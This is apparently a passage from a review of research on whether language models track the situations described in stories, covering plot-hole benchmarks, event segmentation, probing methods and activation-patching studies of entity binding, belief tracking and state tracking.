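### Finding plot holes

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, inserted contradictions into published tales. Their program used GPT-4 models to divide a story into three acts, choose a fact from the first act and rewrite the story as though that fact were false. It then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. For example, a miller who is blind in the first act might be able to see in the third. At least three people checked each result. The final test has 207 stories with a contradiction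 and 207 unaltered ones, averaging 731 words.

| | Correct on whether there is a contradiction | Score when it must also be located |
|---|---|---|
| Nine students of English, on 50 stories | 76% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 67% |
| o1, medium reasoning effort | 70% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 57% | 38% |
| Always answering "no contradiction" | 50% | 50% |
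| Checking sentences in pairs | 53% | 4% |

On the task in the last row, a program that looked for two contradictory sentences almost never found the right place, because sentences that clash in isolation often fit together in a story. For example, a dragon can be in a year-long sleep in one sentence and chase a prince in another if someone woke him in between. Success at this task is therefore better evidence of a situation model than reacting to "vegetarian" and "cheeseburger". One model did as well as the students.

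People's mistakes mostly came from overlooking details, while the models more often misjudged what was happening: they miscounted the characters still alive, treated a bluff as a contradiction or objected to magic in a fairy tale.

On stories averaging 2,703 words, the best model, o1, correctly judged whether there was a contradiction 61% of the time. When it also had to locate the contradiction, it scored 53%, barely above the 51% for always answering that there was none. Ahuja and colleagues did not report human scores for these longer stories. Longer reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet but lowered o3-mini's score for locating contradictions from 52% to 47%.

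Models also introduced contradictions when they summarised fairy tales. One summary left out the brothers who woke the dragon, so the dragon chased the prince while supposedly still asleep. Ahuja and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a detector, and it flagged contradictions in 45% of GPT-4o's summaries, compared with 31% of the original tales. The rate for the original tales suggests that many of the flagged contradictions were false alarms, but the increase is probably real.

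### Following a novel

Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (*Too Long, Didn't Model*, 2025) gave seven models 40 novels, ranging from under 32,000 tokens to over 128,000. The models had to summarise each chapter in a sentence, give the last known location of every character and estimate how much time passes in the story. Because establishing the correct answers for 40 novels would have been too expensive, the researchers compared each model's answers about the whole book with its chapter-by-chapter answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

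GPT-4.1's summaries scored at least 0.80 at every length, while Gemma 3's fell from 0.66 to 0.16 once novels exceeded 64,000 tokens. The models scored far lower on locations, with none above 0.27 even on short novels and GPT-4.1 falling to 0.09 on the longest. The time estimates were more stable, but the models did equally well when they received only the title and author, so their performance is weak evidence that they followed time in the text.

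The location scores measure whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are correct. A model may list even minor characters, such as innkeepers, when it works chapter by chapter, but name only the main characters when given the whole book. It would then score poorly even if every location it gave was right. The decline in scores as texts get longer is better evidence of a problem than the low scores themselves.

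*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) uses a firmer standard, pairs of true and false claims about whole books. Human readers found the task easy, but GPT-4o, the best of ten models, got only 55.8% of the pairs right. The models did better when a single sentence was enough to judge a claim, and worse on speculative fiction with elaborate invented worlds. The weaker results on speculative fiction are consistent with models relying on general knowledge, although such books may be harder for other reasons.

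Newer models still have trouble with length. On *NarrativeWorldBench*, a test based on audio drama serials, every leading closed model covered loses 0.18 to 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 1 between 10 and 200 episodes. *Attention Flows* (2026) compares human and model summaries of 150 novels and finds that people and models draw on the books in systematically different ways. People tend to include events with many causal connections to others. Models may judge these connections differently, or they may just have other habits of summarising.

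### Where one event ends and another begins

Language models come much closer to people's answers when asked where events begin and end. Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, told GPT-3 to copy a story word for word and start a new line whenever one event ended and another began. They compared its boundaries with those of people who had pressed a key to mark them while listening to the same story. The human consensus was the set of places where many people pressed at about the same time.

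In a story called "Pieman", GPT-3 disagreed with the human consensus on boundaries at about 26% of the sentence breaks, compared with 28% for the average listener on a first hearing. This difference doesn't show that GPT-3 is better than a typical person, because someone who marked no boundaries at all would have a lower rate than both. The reported figures imply that the story has 94 sentence breaks and that people agreed on a boundary at about 20 of them, so marking none would give a disagreement rate of only about 21%. GPT-3's boundaries usually matched the consensus better than the same number placed at random, which is a stronger finding.

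Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Event segmentation applications in large language model enabled automated recall assessments*, made a fairer comparison, because their 20 participants read the text, as the models did. When the models' randomness was set low, people agreed more with GPT-4 on event boundaries than with one another, but this was not true of Llama 3. Eleven other people confidently accepted GPT-4's boundaries and were undecided about marks placed in the middle of events. However, the researchers took the texts from Trevor Noah's published memoir and removed the paragraph breaks, which GPT-4 might have remembered and used.

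A model's agreement with people on event boundaries also tells us little about what the model represents. People may perceive a boundary because their predictions fail or, as *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* adds, because they become uncertain about what comes next. A system trained to predict text could detect both signals. It might register a change when Omar comes home at noon without representing that he then moves the key.

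### From a difference to a missing situation model

Models differ from people on several of these tests, but they may still have situation models. Someone learning English might misunderstand "was washing" and still represent the rest of the kitchen scene correctly. A model that fails with one verb form may likewise have misunderstood only the language, so the failure is weak evidence about its situation model unless it also fails when the story states outright that Rob hasn't finished.

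Many of the comparisons lack a human score for the same task. The cheeseburger study includes people's reading times but not their ratings of coherence. A reader who settles for a good-enough interpretation might also rate the incoherent story highly. Where researchers did test people, 29% gave an unexpected answer about Lena, and the students misjudged about a quarter of the plot-hole stories.

The case against a model would be stronger if it failed across several wordings, people succeeded on the same items, and its errors showed that it had the situation wrong. The miscounted characters come closest, because a model that has lost track of who is alive has misrepresented the situation itself. Even these errors are stronger evidence of a faulty situation model than of a missing one.

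The evidence is also uneven across the dimensions that human readers follow.

| Dimension | How well tested in language models |
|---|---|
| Entities and place | Well in short texts, with some human scores; poorly in novels |
| Ongoing and completed events | One set of 16 stories, with models from 2024 |
| Jumps in time | Hardly at all |
| Cause | Mainly one question about the same 16 stories |
| Goals | Hardly at all |
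| Consistency | Several hundred short stories, but few human scores for longer ones |
| Event boundaries | Six texts, but only where the boundaries fall |

*Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) points to a similar gap in research on activations, which has mostly examined properties of single sentences.

Goals are the most serious omission for instruction following, because a helper often has to work out what a request is for. The human experiments would be easy to adapt. In the story about Betty, who starts knitting a sweater, a model should rate it more likely that the sweater is for her mother if Betty has failed to buy her mother a present than if she has already bought one. Both versions can mention the mother and the present equally often, so a difference would have to come from whether Betty has achieved her goal.

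## Reading the described situation from a model's activations

A wrong answer about a story doesn't show where the mistake arose. The model may have failed to track where the key was, or it may have represented the location correctly and then echoed a phrase from the question. A probe reads the fact directly from the model's activations. Probes have produced some of the best-known evidence that language models represent situations, but some of it became much weaker once other researchers checked what the probes had learned.

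### How probing works

Suppose we want to know whether a model represents where the cellar key is.

1. Choose a fact with a known value in every text, such as the key's current location, and write many stories in which it varies.
2. Run the model on each story and save its activations at a fixed token and layer, for example at the full stop after Omar moves the key, halfway up the stack of layers.
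3. Train a simple classifier to predict the location from those numbers, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.
4. Test the classifier on new stories, preferably with different objects and wording.
5. Compare its score with baselines, such as always giving the commonest answer, repeating the initial description, or probing an untrained copy of the model.

The simplest common choice is a linear probe. From a list of activations h, it computes a score w_c·h + b_c for each possible answer c and converts the scores into probabilities:

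p(c | h) = exp(w_c·h + b_c) / Σ_k exp(w_k·h + b_k)

Training the probe sets the constant b_c and the weights w_c, one for each activation. A linear probe can only add up activations in fixed proportions, so it has little capacity to work out the situation itself, but a more powerful probe might do so. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes the extreme case, a probe that extracts the moves of a board game from the activations and then computes the position from those moves.

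Accuracy also misleads when one answer is much more common than the others. For example, a probe might label a key "present" or "not present" in each of ten possible places in 100 stories. The key is in one place per story, so 900 of the 1,000 correct labels are "not present". If training sets all the probe's weights to zero and makes the constant for "not present" 2.2 higher than the constant for "present", the probability of "not present" is exp(2.2) / (exp(2.2) + 1), or about 0.90, whatever the activations are. The probe then labels every place "not present" and is 90% accurate.

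| | Probe that ignores the activations | Probe that partly works |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the key where it is | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Correctly answers "not present" | 900 of 900 | 780 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| Average of the two success rates | 50% | 83% |

A useless probe can have higher accuracy than a useful one. Tang and colleagues warn of this problem in the boxes task, where each box lacks most of the objects, so a probe that always answers "absent" is usually right.

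### Beakers and text adventures

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas probed two small models, BART and T5, on two kinds of text. The Alchemy texts list the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid, then give human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing them. The TextWorld texts are transcripts of a text adventure in which a player walks between rooms, opens doors and picks things up. The researchers first trained the models further on these texts to predict the next instruction or game turn. They trained only the probes on labels for the resulting states.

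Li, Nye and Andreas probed the encoders of BART and T5 for a beaker's final contents by averaging the activations over the words that had described the beaker at the start. This can work because the encoder processes text in both directions, so a later instruction can change the activations of earlier words. In a GPT-style model, the activations for "the first beaker has 2 green" are fixed before the model processes the first instruction, so a probe would have to use the activations of later tokens.

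| | Alchemy: beakers fully correct | TextWorld: objects and pairs of objects fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 96.9% |
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 95.2% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 74.5% |
| Repeating the initial state | 62.7% | 74.1% |
| Giving the commonest final state | 32.4% | 81.8% |

The T5 probe got the whole situation right in 14.3% of Alchemy texts and 53.8% of TextWorld texts. The Alchemy figure is about what we would expect if the probe's errors on the seven beakers were independent, since its accuracy per beaker was 75.5% and 0.755 to the seventh power is 0.14.

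Li, Nye and Andreas then edited the activations. They took two texts with the same seven beakers, one ending with an instruction to drain the first beaker and the other with an instruction to drain the second. In the first text, they replaced the activations for the second beaker's description with those from the second text. If these activations carry the state, the model should then treat both beakers as empty, although neither text described that situation. The edit raised the share of instructions generated by T5 from the first text that made sense with both beakers empty from 37.9% to 75.4%. For BART, the share rose from 20.4% to 57.7%.

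### What the beaker probes had learned

Kim and Schuster later re-examined these results. Each Alchemy instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the beaker states in the test were the same as at the start. In another 24.9%, a beaker that had held liquid was now empty, which could often be inferred from a "drain" instruction alone. Only the remaining 12.4% required combining the initial state with the instructions. The probe was right on 3.1% of those cases, compared with 86.8% of the others.

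The original paper's error analysis points to the same conclusion. When the BART probe was wrong about a beaker, it always gave one of the two trivial answers, either the initial contents (36.8% of errors) or "empty" (63.2%).

TextWorld has a similar weakness. Some of its facts never vary, such as the room a piece of furniture stands in. Even among the facts that do vary, always giving the most common answer from the training data, without reading the text, is right 88.5% of the time, so the 96.9% accuracy is less impressive. The edits have a different weakness, because each one transplanted the effect of a "drain" instruction. They may show only that the word "drain" had changed the model's activations for the beaker it referred to. An edit that made a beaker hold three units of brown liquid after some pouring and mixing would be much stronger evidence.

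BART and T5 may still have represented the beakers despite this result. Li, Nye and Andreas also trained a full BART decoder, which is far more powerful than a linear probe, to write out the final state from the same activations. It got all seven beakers right in 53.5% of cases, compared with none for the version with random weights. Either the activations encoded the state in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the decoder worked it out from what they preserved of the text. Kim and Schuster also leave open whether the models or the set-up was at fault.

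### Control tasks

Researchers can test whether a probe reads an answer from a model's activations or learns it during training by giving the probe labels that the activations shouldn't contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019) did this with parts of speech in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels and used that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

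A linear probe trained on activations from ELMo, an older language model, labelled 97.2% of words correctly and scored 71.2% on random labels. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was therefore 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer did about as well on the real labels, at 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real labels.

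Researchers disagree about how to build such controls. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in the control task, so the best model for the control just memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested it was the most selective. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations cannot encode the information a random task requires.

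A probe that merely repeated each beaker's initial contents could be highly selective, because those contents are in the text and random labels are not. High selectivity therefore doesn't establish that the activations encode the current situation, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats it as a sign that they encode the probed property. As a control, Li, Nye and Andreas tried to read one beaker's state from the words describing another, and barely beat always guessing the most common answer. That result doesn't exclude the shortcut either, because a beaker's initial contents are written in its own description.

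A useful control tests for the specific shortcut a probe is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained a second probe on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main analysis scored higher than their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the cellar key example, the equivalent control would shuffle the final locations among stories in which the key starts in the same place.

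### Time, space, cause and character in BERT

*Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* tests whether BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in blanks, encodes four of the dimensions that human readers follow. Bei, Chun and colleagues used ChatGPT to label 5,088 words and short phrases from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as time, space, causality, character or "others", then checked every label by hand. Their linear probe labelled 94% of the held-out words correctly, against 47% for a probe trained on random numbers with the same variance as BERT's activations.

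The control is too easy to beat. Always choosing the label "others" would have been right for 70.1% of the words. The random numbers also carry no information about which word they represent, so the control probe could not learn that "he" refers to a character. Much of the probe's advantage may come from recognising words, and the researchers themselves propose a baseline that uses only parts of speech.

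The probe did worse on the rarer labels. It found 80% of the time expressions, 66% of the space expressions and six of the eight causal ones in the test, but half of the words it labelled causal were not causal. The whole data set has only 25 causal items, covering seven different expressions, and 17 of the items are "for" or "therefore". When the researchers grouped the activations without using the labels, the groups matched the four dimensions hardly better than chance.

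Even a perfect score would show only that the probe can identify kinds of words, not that BERT represents the situation they describe. If a probe labels "yesterday" as a time expression, we still don't know whether BERT represents which event happened first.

### Who is the nurse

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, tried to recover whole statements about particular people. Their texts describe two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food, and they aimed to read all six facts from the activations of an instruction-tuned Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. There are too many possible facts to train a probe for each, so they built each fact from parts.

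One linear probe picks out the tokens that represent names, and three others pick out countries, occupations and foods. To decide whether Greg or Laura is the nurse, the method compares the activations s and t of two tokens along 50 directions u_i, out of the 5,120 numbers in each list:

d(s, t) = Σ_i σ_i² (u_i·s)(u_i·t)

The weightings σ_i² and the directions come from a calculation based on second derivatives. The method pairs "nurse" with whichever name gives the higher value of d. Feng and colleagues checked that these directions affect the model's output by swapping this part of the activations between two names. The model then attributed each person's country to the other. The swap also worked with a third person, although Feng and colleagues had found the directions using texts about two people.

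The probes were trained only on simple template sentences, then tested on short stories, on Spanish translations, and in cases where something made the model's answers wrong. The table compares probing with asking the model directly. Overlap is the number of facts in both the correct set and the recovered set, divided by the number in either.

| Text | All six facts right: asking / probes | Overlap: asking / probes |
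|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 100% / 97% | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Short stories | 93% / 55% | 0.98 / 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 40% / 26% | 0.78 / 0.78 |
| Template sentences after "Always answer the opposite" | 7% / 98% | 0.49 / 0.99 |
| Short stories after the same sentence | 4% / 55% | 0.48 / 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, with a model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0% / 9% | 0.00 / 0.68 |

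When Feng and colleagues replaced the 50 directions with random ones, the overlap on template sentences dropped from 0.99 to 0.33. Finding all the attributes but assigning half of them to the wrong person would give the same overlap, so the original directions encode which attributes belong to which person.

In the last three rows, the model's answers were wrong or reversed, but its activations still held most of the facts. This is good evidence that a model can give a wrong answer without having a wrong representation. Although Feng and colleagues describe the reversed answers as unfaithful, a model that gives them when instructed to "Always answer the opposite" is arguably following the instruction. On that reading, the result shows that the model keeps the facts separate from the answers it is instructed to give.

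By contrast, when a text gave a person a gender that didn't fit the stereotype for their job, both the model's answers and the probes became less accurate, though the probes less so. Feng and colleagues infer that the stereotype affects how the model binds gender to job as well as how it answers. If so, at least some of the error is in the model's representation of the situation.

One clear limit of the method is that, with three people, the comparison d no longer clearly separated the second from the third, even though the swaps had worked. Another is that the situations described in these texts never change. WorksAs(Greg, nurse) restates a sentence in the text, so recovering it is evidence of a textbase with correct binding. A situation model would also have to be updated if Greg later handed the job to Laura.

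### Othello, street maps and orbits

A record of a board game can list the moves without ever stating the position. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs, those discs flip to the player's colour. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The lists included the square where each disc was placed but not which discs flipped, so the network could not get the position by copying the text.

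Each square had its own probe, which classified it as black, white or empty. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 26.2% of the time on a network with random weights and 1.7% of the time on a trained one. Linear probes were wrong 20.4% of the time on the trained network, which suggested that it stored the board in a nonlinear form.

The earlier probes had used unsuitable labels, and the network predicts both players' moves. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe works when it classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. They could flip a disc in the represented position by adding and subtracting the corresponding directions in the activations, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

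This is about as strong as probing evidence gets, since it combines a hidden state, a simple probe that reads it accurately and a successful intervention. But the conditions were favourable, because every item in the training data depended on the same 64 squares and the network had nothing else to learn. Predicting the text of a story rarely requires such close tracking of the situation, since most sentences that could follow the move of the cellar key are equally likely wherever the key is.

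Other artificial worlds have given less encouraging results. Drożdż and Heilbron contrast the Othello findings with two studies by Vafa and colleagues. In the first, from 2024, a network trained on routes through a city predicted them almost perfectly, but its implicit street map was spatially incoherent. In the second, from 2025, networks trained on the paths of planets had not recovered Newton's mechanics. A network can therefore predict almost perfectly without a correct model of what produces the data.

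The street maps also suggest how probe results could mislead. A probe for the traveller's current location could be right at every junction even if the streets connecting those junctions could not exist together. Similarly, separate probes might place the key in the drawer, the drawer in the desk and the desk in the attic, while the model's output still places the key downstairs. Scoring whole situations as well as single beakers, as Li, Nye and Andreas did, is a partial safeguard. It checks whether the decoded facts are all correct together, but not whether the model combines them.

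Artificial worlds still have an advantage over ordinary prose, because the researcher knows exactly what produced the text. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, use this advantage in a simulated grid that an agent navigates. They write down a causal model of how the text arises and test whether the language model has learned to represent the causal model's hidden variables. They report robust evidence that it has, at least in the grid.

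### Interpreting success and failure

If a linear probe finds the key in new stories, including those where the key has moved and the wording is unfamiliar, then the activations contain its location in an easily readable form. With suitable controls, that meets the second of the five criteria, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Toshniwal (2022), in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, makes this point and tests a model's own predictions instead, for example by checking whether a chess model moves a piece to a square it can legally reach. Such tests and probing can give different results. Interventions like those on the Othello network connect a decoded state with the output more directly.

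A failed probe shows only that this kind of classifier could not read this description of the fact at this token and layer. The Othello network encoded the whole board even though linear probes for black and white failed. Li, Nye and Andreas say that they cannot tell errors in their probe from errors in the representation. A failure is stronger evidence that the information is missing if the same probe reads the initial locations accurately, if the researchers have tried other layers, tokens and descriptions of the fact, and if the model itself answers wrongly on the same stories. When the model answers correctly, the information must have been available somewhere. But the model may have computed the key's location only after the question, in which case a probe at the end of Omar's sentence would have found nothing.

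## Finding out how the model computes the situation

Probes don't show which activations an answer depends on. To find out, researchers most often use activation patching, in which they copy activations from one run of a model into another and see whether the answer changes.

### Activation patching on one sentence pair

Yamakoshi and colleagues used patching in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* to study pronouns that a reader can resolve only with unstated knowledge. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" refers to Paul, but if the last word is "available", "he" refers to George. Grammar doesn't determine which man is meant, so readers rely on knowing that a caller can fail and that the person called can be out.

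They mainly studied ALBERT, an early model that fills in blanks, so they replaced "he" with a blank and compared the probabilities the model gave the two names. The numbers below are invented.

1. Run the model on the "successful" sentence and divide the probability of "Paul" by the probability of "George". Suppose the result is 4.
2. Run it on the "available" sentence and save the activations at every word and layer.
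3. Run the "successful" sentence again, but at one word and one layer, replace the activations with the saved ones. The later layers then compute their results from the replacement.
4. Divide the probabilities again. If the result is now 0.5, the patch has cut the odds of the right answer by a factor of eight. If it is still 4, the answer did not depend on what differed at that spot.
5. Repeat this for every word and layer, and average over many sentence pairs.

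Since the two sentences differ in a single word, a patch can transfer only the effects of that word.

In the early layers, patching the last word strongly changed the model's preference. That effect began to fade around layer 9. By then, patching other positions had begun to change the preference too, first at the blank, then at other words and punctuation, and finally at the two names. In a control version, "They tried to call George but [blank] weren't" (or "wasn't"), grammar alone determines the answer, and the information moved more directly from the verb to the blank.

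The researchers also patched single attention heads. A head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer, each with its own weights. ALBERT has 64 heads, which it reuses in every layer, and 23 of them had a reliable effect in at least one layer. Some moved information from the last word to positions such as the comma, others passed it on to the names, and one in the final layer directed the blank's attention to one of the names.

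This is modest evidence for a situation model. ALBERT got both sentences right in only 31.5% of the 200 pairs, compared with 94.1% for people, and the analysis covers only pairs it got right. Yamakoshi and colleagues also consider whether the heads might carry simple word preferences, such as "pie" over "boat" in "[blank] was tasty", which don't depend on the rest of the text, but a further analysis made this seem unlikely. Patching one head at a time can also miss heads that contribute, because if either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, replacing one of them changes nothing.

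### How a model links a thing to its place

A model that reads about two people and two countries has to keep track of which belongs with which. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model marks both members of a pair with the same label, which they call a binding ID. To answer a question about Bob, it finds the country that has Bob's label. In their account the label is simply added to the activations for the word:

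activations for the k-th name = f(name) + b(k)

activations for the k-th country = g(country) + c(k)

This can be tested. Averaging the activations for second-mentioned countries over many texts and subtracting the average for first-mentioned ones cancels out the countries and leaves c(2) − c(1). Adding that difference to the activation for "France" and subtracting it from the activation for "Thailand" should swap the labels without changing the countries, and the model should then put Alice in Bangkok.

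In a 30-billion-parameter Llama model, the exchange reduced accuracy from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. Exchanging the people's labels had the same effect. Exchanging both sets of labels brought accuracy back to 97% and 99%, so the edits had not simply disrupted the model. Random changes had almost no effect. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large Llama and Pythia model they tested, but they also found that a model solved one question-answering task in another way.

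The label seems to depend largely on order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found directions in the activations that encode whether a pair came first, second or third, and showed that changing this "ordering ID" changes the binding.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced how a model uses such information to answer a question. They gave a seven-billion-parameter Llama the boxes task without any operations, so that a text might say "The apple is in Box F" among six similar statements and end with "Box F contains the". Four groups of heads, 72 in all, produce the answer:

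1. At the first mention of Box F, heads collect information about that statement.
2. At "Box F" in the final sentence, a second group fetches it from the first mention.
3. At the last word, a third group takes it over.
4. A fourth group, also at the last word, uses it to attend to "apple" and raise the probability of that word.

The heads pass along the position of the statement in the list, not the name of the box or the word "apple".

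When the researchers kept the 72 heads and replaced the output of all the others with an average, the model still answered 66% of the items correctly, the same as with every head intact. Guessing would give 14%. In a version of the model tuned on conversations, keeping only the same heads gave 65%, compared with 67% for the full model. That fits Drożdż and Heilbron's finding that instruction tuning helps a model output the information it has tracked but doesn't improve the tracking.

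### Looking back for what a character believes

Nadia's request makes sense only to someone who keeps her information apart from Omar's. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how models do this in stories where, for example, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla then fills another with coffee, and neither knows what the other has done. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes is in her container, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes is in Carla's container.

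Researchers found a pattern they call a lookback. The network makes two copies of a label. It stores one copy, the address, in the story next to some useful information, and places the other, the pointer, at the end of the text after the question. Attention matches the pointer with the address and copies the information to the end of the text. Answering the question about Carla takes two lookbacks. The first uses the labels of Carla and her container to find that the answer is the second drink, and the next uses that result to retrieve the word "coffee".

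One patch shows the two stages especially clearly. The researchers wrote another story with the characters and containers in reverse order and with new drinks, so that the answer to the same question was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied activations at the last token from this story into the run on the original one. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, patching after layer 56 produced "tea", because the last token already held the word itself. Patching between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", which is the wrong answer for both stories but the first drink in the original, because in those layers the last token held only a pointer to the first drink.

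If a story says that one character can see what another does, a third lookback makes the second character's information available for questions about the first. Prakash and colleagues could not establish exactly what this lookback carries. The characters in their stories fill each container only once, so the experiments are better evidence of how a model handles a character's ignorance than of how it would handle an outdated belief like Nadia's.

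The pattern makes sense for a program that processes a text before it has the question. The program can't work out every possible answer in advance, but it can store labelled information and retrieve the relevant part when the question comes.

### When order is not enough

Labels based on order work well in short lists but badly in the middle of long ones. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that models combine them with two other methods. In one example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activations at the last token from the second text into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. The model's new answer shows what those activations contained.

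| What the copied activations specify | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| The second clause | jam |
| Whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| The word "pie" | pie |

Models need the third method, even though it looks redundant, to answer questions such as "Who loves tea?" Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so the activations at "Tim" cannot contain information about "tea", which comes after it. The model must first use "tea" to find a pointer to "Tim".

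The researchers also gave a two-billion-parameter Gemma model lists of 20 clauses, each linking three items. Position decided the answer at either end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from clauses close to the one the position pointed to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore gave the i-th candidate a score with three parts:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

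N is a bell curve around the position i_P, and its width σ is greater in the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals one if i is the clause that the second or third method picks out, and zero otherwise. The formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item in the clause the question asked for. Predictions based on the older view, that the model picks the clause at one exact position, scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all candidates as equally likely. Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters mixed the three methods in much the same way.

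The bell curve suggests that a model that makes a mistake about the tenth container in a long inventory is likely to output the contents of the ninth or eleventh instead.

### Combining changes in parallel

In all these binding experiments, everything stays where the text first puts it. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) instead trained models on texts that consist only of changes. Each text listed 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, and the model had to give the current order after every one.

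Applying the rearrangements one at a time, one per layer, would take a network 100 layers, but it can use far fewer by combining them in pairs. Suppose three tins stand in the order ABC, and someone swaps the first two, then the last two, then repeats both swaps. Step by step, this gives BAC, BCA, CBA and CAB. Each pair of swaps just moves the first tin to the end, and doing that twice turns ABC into BCA and then CAB. A network can combine neighbouring rearrangements in one layer and combine the results in the next, doubling the number covered with each layer. Seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements, since 2^7 = 128.

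Patching and probes both gave the pattern this method predicts. Some models used the method directly. Others first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then combined rearrangements to find which of the remaining orders was correct. Models that used the odd-or-even shortcut generally did worse on sequences longer than those in training. The order of the training examples could determine which method a model learned. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any of the models worked step by step.

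These networks have the current order at every point, although they don't get it by revising the previous one. But their training required an answer after every change, which ordinary text doesn't. Drożdż and Heilbron point out that such results show what a transformer (the type of network behind these language models) can compute, but not that it learns to do this from natural language or uses it to understand a story. Li and colleagues also leave this question open.

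Stories may also require an easier kind of state tracking. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) classifies tasks by how each change depends on the previous state. The simplest tasks involve facts that never change, so the model only has to retrieve them. In the next class, each change replaces the old value with a new one that doesn't depend on it. For example, "Omar puts the key in the drawer" determines where the key is, wherever it was before. Swapping the contents of two tins is harder, because the result depends on what they already held. Most operations in the boxes task name the object and the box, so a model could do the task by finding the relevant statements when it needs them.

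### Looking for a running record

Tang and colleagues tested whether models do it that way, mainly using the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They gave the models the boxes task with up to 12 operations. They then trained one probe of each type for each of the 100 possible objects, using the activations at the last word of "Box 1 contains the". The table gives accuracy for Code Llama, counting only objects that the text mentions.

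| What the probe has to determine | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the seven boxes the object is in, if any | Below 0.3 | About 0.12 |
| Whether the object is in the box the question is about | Nearly 0.9 | About 0.5 |

Other probes reliably identified which objects the text had mentioned. So the activations contained the list of objects and something about the queried box, but no readable map of all the boxes. The larger model showed the same pattern. Probing the activations at the full stop after the last operation, just before the question, worked no better, so there was no readable map there either.

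The figure of nearly 0.9 overstates how well the second set of probes did, since always answering "not in this box" would be right roughly six times out of seven. Two other figures are more informative. For Code Llama, the probes found 63% of the objects that were in the queried box, and 57% of the objects they placed there belonged there. Tang and colleagues also probed each box's number in every operation, where a model that updated its record of the box as it read could have stored that record. Those probes found only 29% of the objects, and only 13% of the objects they reported were correct. The contrast still holds, but the contents of the queried box are much harder to decode than 0.9 suggests.

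The model might still go through the operations in order, in successive layers, once it has the question. In that case, probes should find the box's earlier contents in earlier layers than its final contents, but they didn't. The model seems to gather everything relevant to the queried box at about the same time.

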